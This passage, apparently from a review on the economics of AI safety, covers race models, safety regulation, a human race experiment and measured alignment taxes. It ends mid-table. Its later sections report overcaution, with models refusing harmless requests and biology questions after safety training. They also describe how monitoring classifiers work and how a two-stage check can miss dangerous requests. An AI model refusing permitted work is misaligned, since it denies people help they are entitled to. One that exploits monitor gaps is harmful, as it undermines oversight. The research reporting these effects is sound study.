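*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewarding safe developers with punishing unsafe ones. In each round of the modelled race, two developers each choose to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work costs nothing extra and proceeds at a higher speed, s. The developers split an income b from intermediate products in proportion to their speeds. The table gives the first developer's payoff in each round.

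| First developer | Second works safely | Second works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Works safely | b/2 − c | b/(s+1) − c |
| Works unsafely | sb/(s+1) | b/2 |

The developer that finishes first also takes a large commercial reward, and two that finish together split it. But a developer that worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

Suppose unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work (s = 1.5) and the risk of disaster is 60%. With the other values that Han and colleagues used, two safe developers earn an average of 51 each per round. If one switches to unsafe work, it earns 61 and its rival earns 0.6. If both switch, they earn 31 each. Each developer earns more by working unsafely whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if they both worked safely than if neither did.

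Whether such a conflict arises depends on the risk of disaster. When the commercial reward is large, there are three regions:

- If the risk is below 1 − 1/s, or 0.33 in this example, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, and developers choose unsafe work.
- If the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, two safe developers earn more, but unsafe work still spreads.
- If the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78, safe work spreads without any incentive.

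The lower boundary depends only on speed. Two unsafe developers earn rewards 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they are better off as a pair if their chance of avoiding a disaster is above 1/1.5, or 67%. The upper boundary also depends on imitation, because developers in this model copy whoever earns more. Suppose half of a developer's rivals are safe and half are unsafe. An unsafe developer gets the whole commercial reward against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Unsafe developers therefore earn three times as much, or 4.5 times as much with their speed included, so safe work spreads only if unsafe developers' chance of avoiding disaster is below 1/4.5, or 22%.

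Han and colleagues then let safe developers slow down an unsafe developer, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research, or speed up another safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slowed the developer that took it.

Punishment can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. If it is strong enough to stop unsafe developers altogether, punishers can displace them throughout the middle region. Rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. When the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, the risk above which rewarders can displace unsafe developers falls from 0.78 to 0.44.

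But rewarders do not last, because other safe developers accept their help without giving any in return and soon outnumber them. Unsafe work can then spread again until new rewarders appear. In most of the middle region, punishment therefore reduces unsafe work at least as much as rewards do. The exception is a reward that slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient by much more.

Punishment does worse when the risk is low. If punishing places little burden on the punisher and has a strong effect on the target, punishers come to dominate even where all the developers would gain from working faster. Rewards avoid this problem because they don't change the speed of unsafe developers. Han and colleagues concluded that rewards are the better choice when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishment may be more effective when the danger is clearly high.

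However, a disaster in this model hurts only the developer that causes it. A company that could lose only its own product may accept a 30% risk of disaster, but bystanders who could be harmed would be unlikely to. The finding that punishment can slow development too much therefore applies to ordinary business failures, not to technologies that endanger the public.

The model is also only weak evidence for paying developers to be safe. Its developers reward each other with gains in speed, to their own disadvantage, whereas a government would pay in cash. Government rewards should work better in one respect, because a government is not in the race and so cannot fall behind less generous rivals. But a developer might not spend the cash on speed, and if it did, it could reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

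### When safety gains make developers bolder

Gan calculated how much of a safety gain three racing labs could lose by going faster, a loss called the rebound. In the main scenario, if every lab had to put 25% of its chips into safety research instead of 5%, the labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their chips. The probability of catastrophe would then fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

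The result is modest partly because the race speeds up and partly because each extra safety chip helps less than the last. In Gan's model, labs learn half of what they know about safety without dedicated chips, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of chips they set aside for safety. Five times as many safety chips therefore speed up learning by only about 62%.

Gan also calculated what would happen if safety research became more productive without using more chips. The table shows the rebound separately from the rest of the effect.

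| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs did not speed up | Chips racing labs put into capability research | Risk after they speed up | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | none |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

When there is less danger, labs gain less from delay, so they speed up. Even after this, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the improvement remains, so safety research is still worth funding in this scenario. But it achieves much less than a limit on speed. Under a common rule, the probability of catastrophe would be 4.1% if labs put 25% of their chips into safety research, compared with 5.8% if they put in the usual 5%.

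The rebound may be smaller in practice. A lab that puts 25% of its chips into safety research and 75% into capability research has none left to serve customers. Labs in Gan's model accept this because the model leaves out the income they would lose, but a real lab would have to explain that loss to its investors.

Under other assumptions, a rebound can outweigh the original gain. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. A state that knows more can build a more powerful version. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff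 by e, which again measures enmity.

In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. What the states do depends on the risk of the most powerful version:

- Above about 20%, both can hold back while one is ahead. If the laggard catches up, they use the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both use the most powerful version if they draw level.
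- Below about 17%, both use the most powerful version they have straight away.

Suppose the risk of using the most powerful version is 22%. With the other values in the example, the race ends in disaster about 4% of the time. If researchers reduce the risk to 15%, both states start using that version, and the race ends in disaster about 16% of the time. Even if they reduced it to 6%, the total would be about 6%, still more than at the start. (Where several outcomes are possible, Stafford and colleagues report the safest one.)

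This reversal occurs only if the states had been holding back because of the danger. When enmity is high, they are more likely to use their most powerful versions anyway, so any improvement in safety reduces the total risk. Sharing safety research is therefore more likely to reduce risk between bitter enemies than between mild rivals, who might otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share findings until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a weaker version safe enough to replace the powerful one.

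The same reasoning applies to a company, where the effect of a safety improvement depends on whether safety concerns are holding back a release. If a lab would have released a model anyway, the improvement is a gain. But if it has kept the model private because it is too dangerous, a modest safety improvement could lead to a release that increases the overall risk. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, this can happen without competition, but competition often makes the effect larger.

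In the model of states, a hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of success may gamble on an unsafe version because waiting would probably mean losing. If it caught up, it could achieve the same capability more safely, so helping it catch up can reduce the risk. Helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up can also reduce it. Jensen and colleagues also found that a very large advantage for one competitor was safer than a small one, although in their model closing the gap usually increases the risk when the alignment tax is high. Stafford and colleagues caution against taking sides on this basis and think that reducing enmity may work better.

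### What customers will pay for

In Tsoy's model of travel agencies that run chatbots on one supplier's language model, safety training reduces the cost of the chatbots' mistakes, and an agency with lower costs can take customers from its rivals. In an example with five agencies whose services are very similar (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), one agency reduces the cost of its mistakes. Its own profit rises about 3.7 times as much as the whole industry's, so nearly three-quarters of its gain comes at its rivals' expense.

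If doubling the amount of safety data halves the avoidable cost of mistakes, each agency uses about 1.9 times as much data as would maximise the industry's profit. This may be more than is best for the agencies and their customers combined, but that comparison leaves out the harm that mistakes do to customers, so it does not show that there is too much safety.

In Tsoy's model, each agency aims for a lower level of chatbot safety as the number of competing agencies rises, because each earns less profit and so has less to gain from safety training. That level is still higher than the industry as a whole would choose.

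The supplier has a different problem, which is that it may not recover the cost of worthwhile safety training. Suppose that $6 million of training would save each of ten agencies $1 million. The training is worth doing because the total savings are $10 million. But the supplier negotiates a fee with each agency separately and, if the two sides have equal bargaining power, can recover at most half of the savings, or $5 million. The agencies would be better off if they covered the remaining $1 million together, but no single agency has a reason to pay it alone.

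How much the supplier invests in safety also depends on how it charges. With the five agencies above, the supplier would recover half of what safety training is worth to them through a flat subscription, but only about 35% through a fee for each piece of text the model processes. A fee for each use makes the agencies use the model less, so the supplier invests less in safety.

A government could fill the gap with a subsidy, but it would need to know who is doing the safety work. If the agencies still do some of the training, more training by the supplier leads them to do less, and the total stays the same until they stop altogether. In that case, only a subsidy to the agencies raises the total. Once the supplier does all the training, the subsidy has to go to the supplier.

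Tsoy's results depend on mistakes being frequent and costly for the agency. The cost of mistakes grows with use and falls predictably as the supplier or an agency adds safety data, so both can work out what more training is worth. They would have no similar record of catastrophes to learn from, and much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people who never dealt with the agency.

### Minimum standards along the supply chain

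When the market provides too little safety, a government can require a minimum. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak requirement can make products less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

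In a simple version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and the two companies split the revenue equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows the effect of different minimum standards.

| Minimum standard | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
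| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no standard, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives. If the developer did nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and the developer would lose revenue. A standard of 0.38 protects the developer from this loss because the specialist now has to reach 0.38 by itself. The developer then earns slightly more by doing nothing, so it does nothing, and the final product is less safe than without the standard. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist has this effect.

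Standards for both companies can make both better off. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than with no standard. They could not rely on a voluntary promise to do the same, because once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist could raise its earnings from 0.25 to 0.313 by breaking its promise and adding only 0.25. With a legal standard, each can count on the other to comply. This is a rare case in which safety rules raise the profits of the companies they bind, although it assumes customers pay for every improvement in safety.

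Tsoy's model does not produce the backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes this to Laufer and colleagues' model, which simplifies costs and does not directly represent competition between specialists or the bargaining process. The costs matter because they determine how a specialist reacts when it receives a less safe model. The agencies in Tsoy's model have a target level of safety and make up any shortfall themselves, so a standard below their target changes nothing. By contrast, the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' example makes up a shortfall only when the law requires it.

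The timing of the bargain also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the two companies agree how to split revenue before either does any safety work, so the developer can leave the work to the specialist without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's model, the supplier does its safety work before negotiating. If the supplier leaves too much safety work to the agencies, they have to pay for more training and will agree to pay only a lower fee.

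A government that does not know which model fits a particular market would take less risk by setting standards for the developer as well as the specialist. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the developer lowers total safety training only if it is so strict that the developer leaves the market.

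## An experiment with people in a simulated AI race

Race models assume that competitors weigh danger against the chance of winning and then do whatever benefits them most. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recorded how people behaved in a simulated race. The players took the role of companies, so the results bear on rivalry between countries only by analogy.

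### The rules of the race

The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Software paired each player with an anonymous rival. In every round, both chose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A Safe move advanced the player's company one step, and an Unsafe move advanced it one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more points straight away, with each point worth 2p.

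| Points earned in the round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player with more steps received 100 points, which represented the commercial reward. Tied players got 50 each.

At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk set for their group, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no setback and kept their round-by-round pay.

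The table gives a player's expected points over nine rounds, the average length, if both players stick to one kind of move.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, playing Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, players earn more by doing the same as their rival. But players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, and a single Unsafe move wins outright against a rival who never makes one. In a nine-round race under the 90% maximum, that one move carries a 10% risk of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 points to 99. Players therefore had a strong reason to play Unsafe at least once, even in the most dangerous version of the game.

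### The level of risk and attitudes to risk

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that players would choose Safe more often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% maximum, and that a person's attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time.

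To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had each person choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The choice barely predicted how people then played. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a larger team that included both experimenters, put the correlation at −0.015.

The data are compatible with the level of risk having a modest effect or none. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how people played in the first two. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which in a simple comparison is significantly more than in either of the other groups. However, the groups played at different times and differed in who took part. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers allowed for such differences, and for the influence that two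 players in a pair have on each other, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

### Responding to a rival's last move

Neither prediction was supported, so the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players tended to do what their rival had just done. A rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe next by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). A player with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one.

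The figure of 1.8 applies to players who had just played Safe themselves, with an average gap between the companies. For players who had just played Unsafe, the odds were about 2.7 times as high, but the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

The race models differ on whether one company's restraint would spread to others. In the experiment, restraint spread to some extent between two players who could each see all of the other's past moves. Companies rarely see each other's safety work that clearly.

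The size of the effect is uncertain. In a second analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han let each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play. The coefficient fell to 0.282, an odds ratio of about 1.3, and just missed the usual threshold for significance. Two players in a pair may have made similar choices partly because both happened to be bold or cautious. But a pair's general level is itself partly a result of the players copying each other, so the second analysis may understate the effect.

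Most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained. Pham and colleagues tried to predict each choice from the players' last moves, the gap between them, the risk level and the round number. Their method scored 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They also reproduced the original coefficient almost exactly. Because they used the same data, this confirms the calculation but does not show that new players would behave the same way.

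### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The paper's title presents falling behind as the main factor, but the evidence for that is less straightforward. In Fernández Domingos and Han's regression, the effect of a player's position can depend on what both players did in the previous round. Adding the coefficients for each case gives the following.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe for each step ahead |
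|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both played Unsafe | 23% higher |

After two Safe moves, players who were behind were more likely to play Unsafe than players who were ahead, as the paper's title suggests, though the difference is only just significant (p = 0.048). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect of being behind is reversed, and players made Unsafe moves more than half the time. In a simpler regression with a single effect of position for all four cases, that effect is close to zero.

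The picture is mixed partly because people who like playing Unsafe get ahead by doing so. Pham and colleagues found that winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The leaders therefore include many habitual risk-takers, which could hide a real tendency for people to take risks when they fall behind. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of being ahead or behind from the effect of players' habits.

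The rules could also explain why players who were behind took risks. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to catch up could collect the higher pay for Unsafe moves without any danger. Such a player might choose Unsafe even with no fear of falling behind. A real company in second place doesn't have this protection, because its product can still cause an accident.

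### The four-strategy model

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han modeled a population in which everyone follows one of four strategies. Some always play Safe and some always play Unsafe. The others start with either Safe or Unsafe, then copy their rival's last move. People occasionally switch strategy, and they are more likely to adopt one that earns more.

Always playing Unsafe does best when the maximum is 10%. With a maximum of 60%, the most common strategy is to start Unsafe and then copy the rival, and with 90%, it is to start Safe and then copy. Always playing Safe is never stable, because a rival can beat it with one Unsafe move. Starting Safe succeeds partly because losers are protected from setbacks. Against an Unsafe rival, a player who starts Safe and then copies stays half a step behind for the whole race, and so is never exposed to a setback.

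If people reliably adopt whatever strategy earns more, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% in the three groups. Real players chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The researchers got a better fit by assuming that earnings hardly affect which strategies spread. In the fitted version, a player comparing strategies has only a 55% chance of adopting one that earns 20 points more, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers also chose the four strategies after seeing how people had played. The model may explain the behaviour, but its fit is weak evidence that it does.

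### Earlier experiments on contests and risk

Every group in the AI race had one rival and the same reward for winning, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) varied the competition in *No guts, no glory*. They gave 192 students 100 points per round to bet in a lottery with a 20% chance of winning, and paid cash to whoever finished the round with the most points. Betting nothing was always the best strategy. The average bet was 18 points with two contestants and 37 with four. It rose to about 50 when the four contestants also learned the winner's score after each round, and a high winning score led the others to bet more in the next round. Publicizing a winner's success can apparently encourage imitation even when the winner was just lucky.

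In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) compared two-player and eight-player contests. People were especially likely to take more risk when there were more players and small differences in performance also had a greater effect on the result.

Studies of how a contestant's position affects risk-taking are less consistent. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) found that risk-taking depends on the size of the lead and on whether the contestants' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) cites research in which leading fund managers took more risk and trailing ones took less.

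Professionals may also respond differently from the general public. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) compared 657 finance professionals with 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when they saw a ranking, even if no money depended on it, while students did so only when rank affected their pay. An experiment with members of the public could therefore understate how strongly executives react to rankings of AI models.

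Attitudes to risk do matter in some competitions. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (*Competition and Risk-Taking*, 2022) studied professional biathletes, who shoot less accurately if they ski fast just before the range. Athletes skied faster when rivals were close, and those who were more willing to take risks in general also took more in races. The AI race experiment measured willingness to take risks by a single choice among six small gambles, which may have been too crude to detect a similar effect.

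Some people may also play Unsafe because they enjoy the risk. *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (2024) found behaviour consistent with enjoying risk for its own sake and with short-sighted reasoning about the opponent. A company's board might also be short-sighted, but it would have more to lose from gambling for fun.

### How to test a safety prize

The experiment offered players nothing extra for being careful and had no equivalent of the rewards and punishments in Han and colleagues' earlier model, so it cannot show whether a safety prize would work. The stakes were also small, with £2 for winning, and each player decided alone within two minutes. A setback cost the winner their earnings but did not affect the rival's. People might take more risk when others bear part of the loss, or less if they care about them.

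A test of a safety prize could keep the 60% maximum, let a setback wipe out both players' earnings, and assign pairs at random to four groups:

- Players receive no payment for safety.
- Each player who never plays Unsafe receives a safety prize of 45 points.
- Only one player in each pair can earn the safety prize, and the rival does not know about it.
- Each player receives 45 points whatever they do, to check whether extra money alone changes how people play.

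The prize would be 45 points because, in a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move raises expected earnings from 59 points to 103, and a prize below 44 would leave that move profitable. Paying both players would cost 90 points, nearly as much as the commercial reward. A sponsor could spend less if one player's restraint made the other more careful, which the third group would test. If the rival of a player who can earn the prize also became more careful, that would be much better evidence of this effect than the correlations in the original experiment.

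The test would need more people than the original, whose groups of roughly 100 to 140 were barely large enough to detect a difference of eight percentage points. AI models would be poor substitutes for people, though they would cost less. When Pham and colleagues had seven models play the original game, the share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83% across models, and people's patterns of play varied more than any single model's.

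Real safety prizes usually pay for a result that others can use, so another version of the game should include such a result. The first player to make four Safe moves could win the safety prize, and winning it would lower the maximum risk for both players from 60% to 30%. If players then made more Unsafe moves, the experimenters could measure how much of the safety gain those moves cancelled.

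## Measurements on AI models: what safety work costs or adds in performance

Researchers can check whether safety work lowers an AI model's performance by testing the same model before and after safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) calls any drop in the model's reasoning score a "safety tax", which is one form of the alignment tax. These tests concern single models, not companies or countries.

### Training with human feedback

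In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI began with GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next word of text. Contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to give answers that people would rank highly. The contractors preferred the new model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

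At first, the training also lowered the model's scores on several standard tests. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. The table gives scores for the largest models when given a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Human feedback only | Original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
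| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Without worked examples, the recovery was less complete, and the final model still scored 4.5 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2. Mixing in the original text also doubled the length of the human-feedback training.

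These losses mattered little commercially. Only about 18% of customers' requests were for answering questions or sorting text into categories, the tasks that standard tests usually measure, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. The contractors preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 needed, so Ouyang and colleagues concluded that more alignment work would serve these customers better than a bigger model.

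Some of this improvement came from following instructions better, which makes a model more useful to everyone, including people who intend harm. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic.

### Reasoning models

The tax can be much larger in reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One set had short refusals with the same brief reasoning each time, and the other, from the SafeChain dataset, had refusals with long reasoning.

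| Stage of training | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or trained on long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. The long refusals harmed reasoning much less but also reduced harmful answers much less. Because the two models ended at very different levels of safety, this comparison does not show which set is more efficient. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes measuring the performance loss at a fixed safety level for this reason.

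A model can lose reasoning ability without becoming safer. When Huang and colleagues trained a second model, LIMO32B, on the long refusals, its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 49% to 41%, and it gave harmful answers about as often as before. A third model, DeepSeek32B, lost only one point on the same test and became somewhat safer. The researchers suspected that its loss was small because the SafeChain data, written by another DeepSeek model, resembled its own text.

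*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on a smaller version of s1.1. Training on the short refusals cut the model's average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the refusals in its own words, the score fell only to 48.7%, and the share of safe answers was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the original refusals. The loss grew with the mismatch between the training text and the model's usual output. Ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, which suggests it could already recognise them.

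A later method avoids fixed examples. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let a model write its own answers and compared them, word by word, with what a copy of the model would have written if instructed to be safe. They then trained the model to match the copy more closely. The model and the copy differ mostly in the first few words, where a model starts to comply or refuse, so the training changes little else. The table gives results before and after training.

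| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 to 48.0 | 66% to 15% | 0.2% to 7.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 to 72.0 | 49% to 4% | 0% to 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 to 86.6 | 27% to 2% | 0.5% to 11.3% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 to 60.9 | 73% to 32% | 0.5% to 8.7% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 to 71.8 | 55% to 9% | 0.5% to 8.1% |

Four of the five models improved their reasoning scores or lost no more than about a point. But all five refused harmless requests more often, and Qwen3-1.7B refused a fifth of them. Part of the performance loss had moved from reasoning to refusals, where a reasoning test would not detect it.

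Becoming safer probably did not cause Qwen3-8B's improvement. Its coding scores rose, while its maths and science scores fell slightly. Training on SafeChain raised one of the two coding scores by almost as much, even though it made the model answer harmful questions more often.

Researchers disagree about whether some loss of performance is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss and notes that a slight one remained even after researchers tried to remove it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that one must fall. The newer results fit the second view better. Huang and colleagues' crude short-refusal training took ten minutes on eight chips and included no reasoning examples to protect the model's abilities,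 so the loss it caused does not establish the smallest loss possible.

Strong reasoning and safety can also occur together. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, though this ranking cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of each developer's safety training.

Tsoy's theoretical model assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful. Companies have already chosen the balance of safety and usefulness that suits their business, and more data only helps them reach it more accurately. This assumption is plausible for everyday errors if companies use the better training methods. It is less plausible for rare catastrophes, because preventing them may require a company to refuse requests that its customers would pay to have answered.

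### Running costs and wrongful refusals

Companies also use classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. These do not change the underlying model, but they use computing power and block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that resisted attacks well but used a lot of computing power and refused too many harmless requests. Adding an updated version cut the success rate of attacks in tests from 86% to 4.4%, while using 23.7% more computing power and raising the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

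A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described a system that needs much less computing power. A lightweight check, which reuses calculations the model has already made, screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system needs about 1% more computing power than the model alone, and it refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it uses one-fortieth as much computing power as the baseline classifier, which examined every conversation in full. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on answering users, the extra computing cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.

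Some safeguards take more computing power than this. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have it use tools, and that OpenAI says this takes significant computing power. The paper also notes that reducing the computation usually involves a loss elsewhere. In a two-stage system, for example, a dangerous request that the simpler first check misses never reaches the stronger classifier.

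A model with a low average refusal rate can still have a high one in a particular field. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences, some harmless and some coding for toxins.

| Model | Refused to assess toxins | Refused to assess harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |

Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but far fewer harmless sequences. Much of the disruption to biologists' work therefore depended on how accurately each model distinguished the two, not only on how readily it refused.

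Biologists had a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When its safeguards block a question, an older and weaker model answers instead. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this happened to almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic's tests had found that the model could give significant help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules its classifiers follow, which reduced switches to the older model by about 85% in its testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic, 2026).

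Comparing a guarded model with an unguarded one may also overstate what safeguards cost the company. If a lab would otherwise withhold a dangerous model, safeguards allow it to sell the model. This makes the company more competitive, even though the safeguards make the model less useful.

### Safety tests that measure capability

A safety score can rise without any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then checked how closely the models' rankings on various safety tests matched their capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. They scored every safety test so that higher meant safer.

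| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Having confidence that matches accuracy | 20% |
| Resisting attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers | −31% |
| Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

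For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with each other. About half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability, so a developer could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress in safety. More capable models did worse on some safety tests, so a rise in truthfulness does not mean the overall risk has fallen.

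Safety work can improve a property even when scores for that property correlate highly with capability. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3 because of its training rather than its size. But a funder cannot tell from the score alone whether a gain came from safety work or from a more capable model.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* studies how much safety data or computing power a method needs to bring models of different capability to the same level of safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, cheaper chips make a race safer only if safety keeps up with performance, and reliable estimates would help determine whether it does.

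### What a subsidy or safety prize should pay for

Suppose a government offers $10 million for the first model that makes false claims in fewer than 5% of its answers. The best models are at 8%, down from 12% a year earlier, and would probably reach 5% next year anyway. The government would be paying for an improvement that customers already reward, and a lab might win just by having the most chips.

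A better competition would have every entrant improve the same open model, so that differences in score could not come from model size. It would also set a minimum score for reasoning and a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. Without the limit on refusals, Qwen3-1.7B would look like a clear success in Fu and colleagues' results, even though it refused a fifth of harmless requests.

Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often ignore norms such as holding the model constant when they reuse a test. A prize sponsor could enforce such a rule by withholding the money. Grants have a similar problem, because applicants have a reason to describe capability research as safety research. Sponsors can also pay for better tests, as the SafeBench competition did.

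The case for public money depends on how safety work affects performance. Some safety work has little effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for instance, added synthetic text about AI to the data models first learn from, which made the models better aligned and only marginally affected their general abilities.

| Effect on performance | Examples | A company's reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
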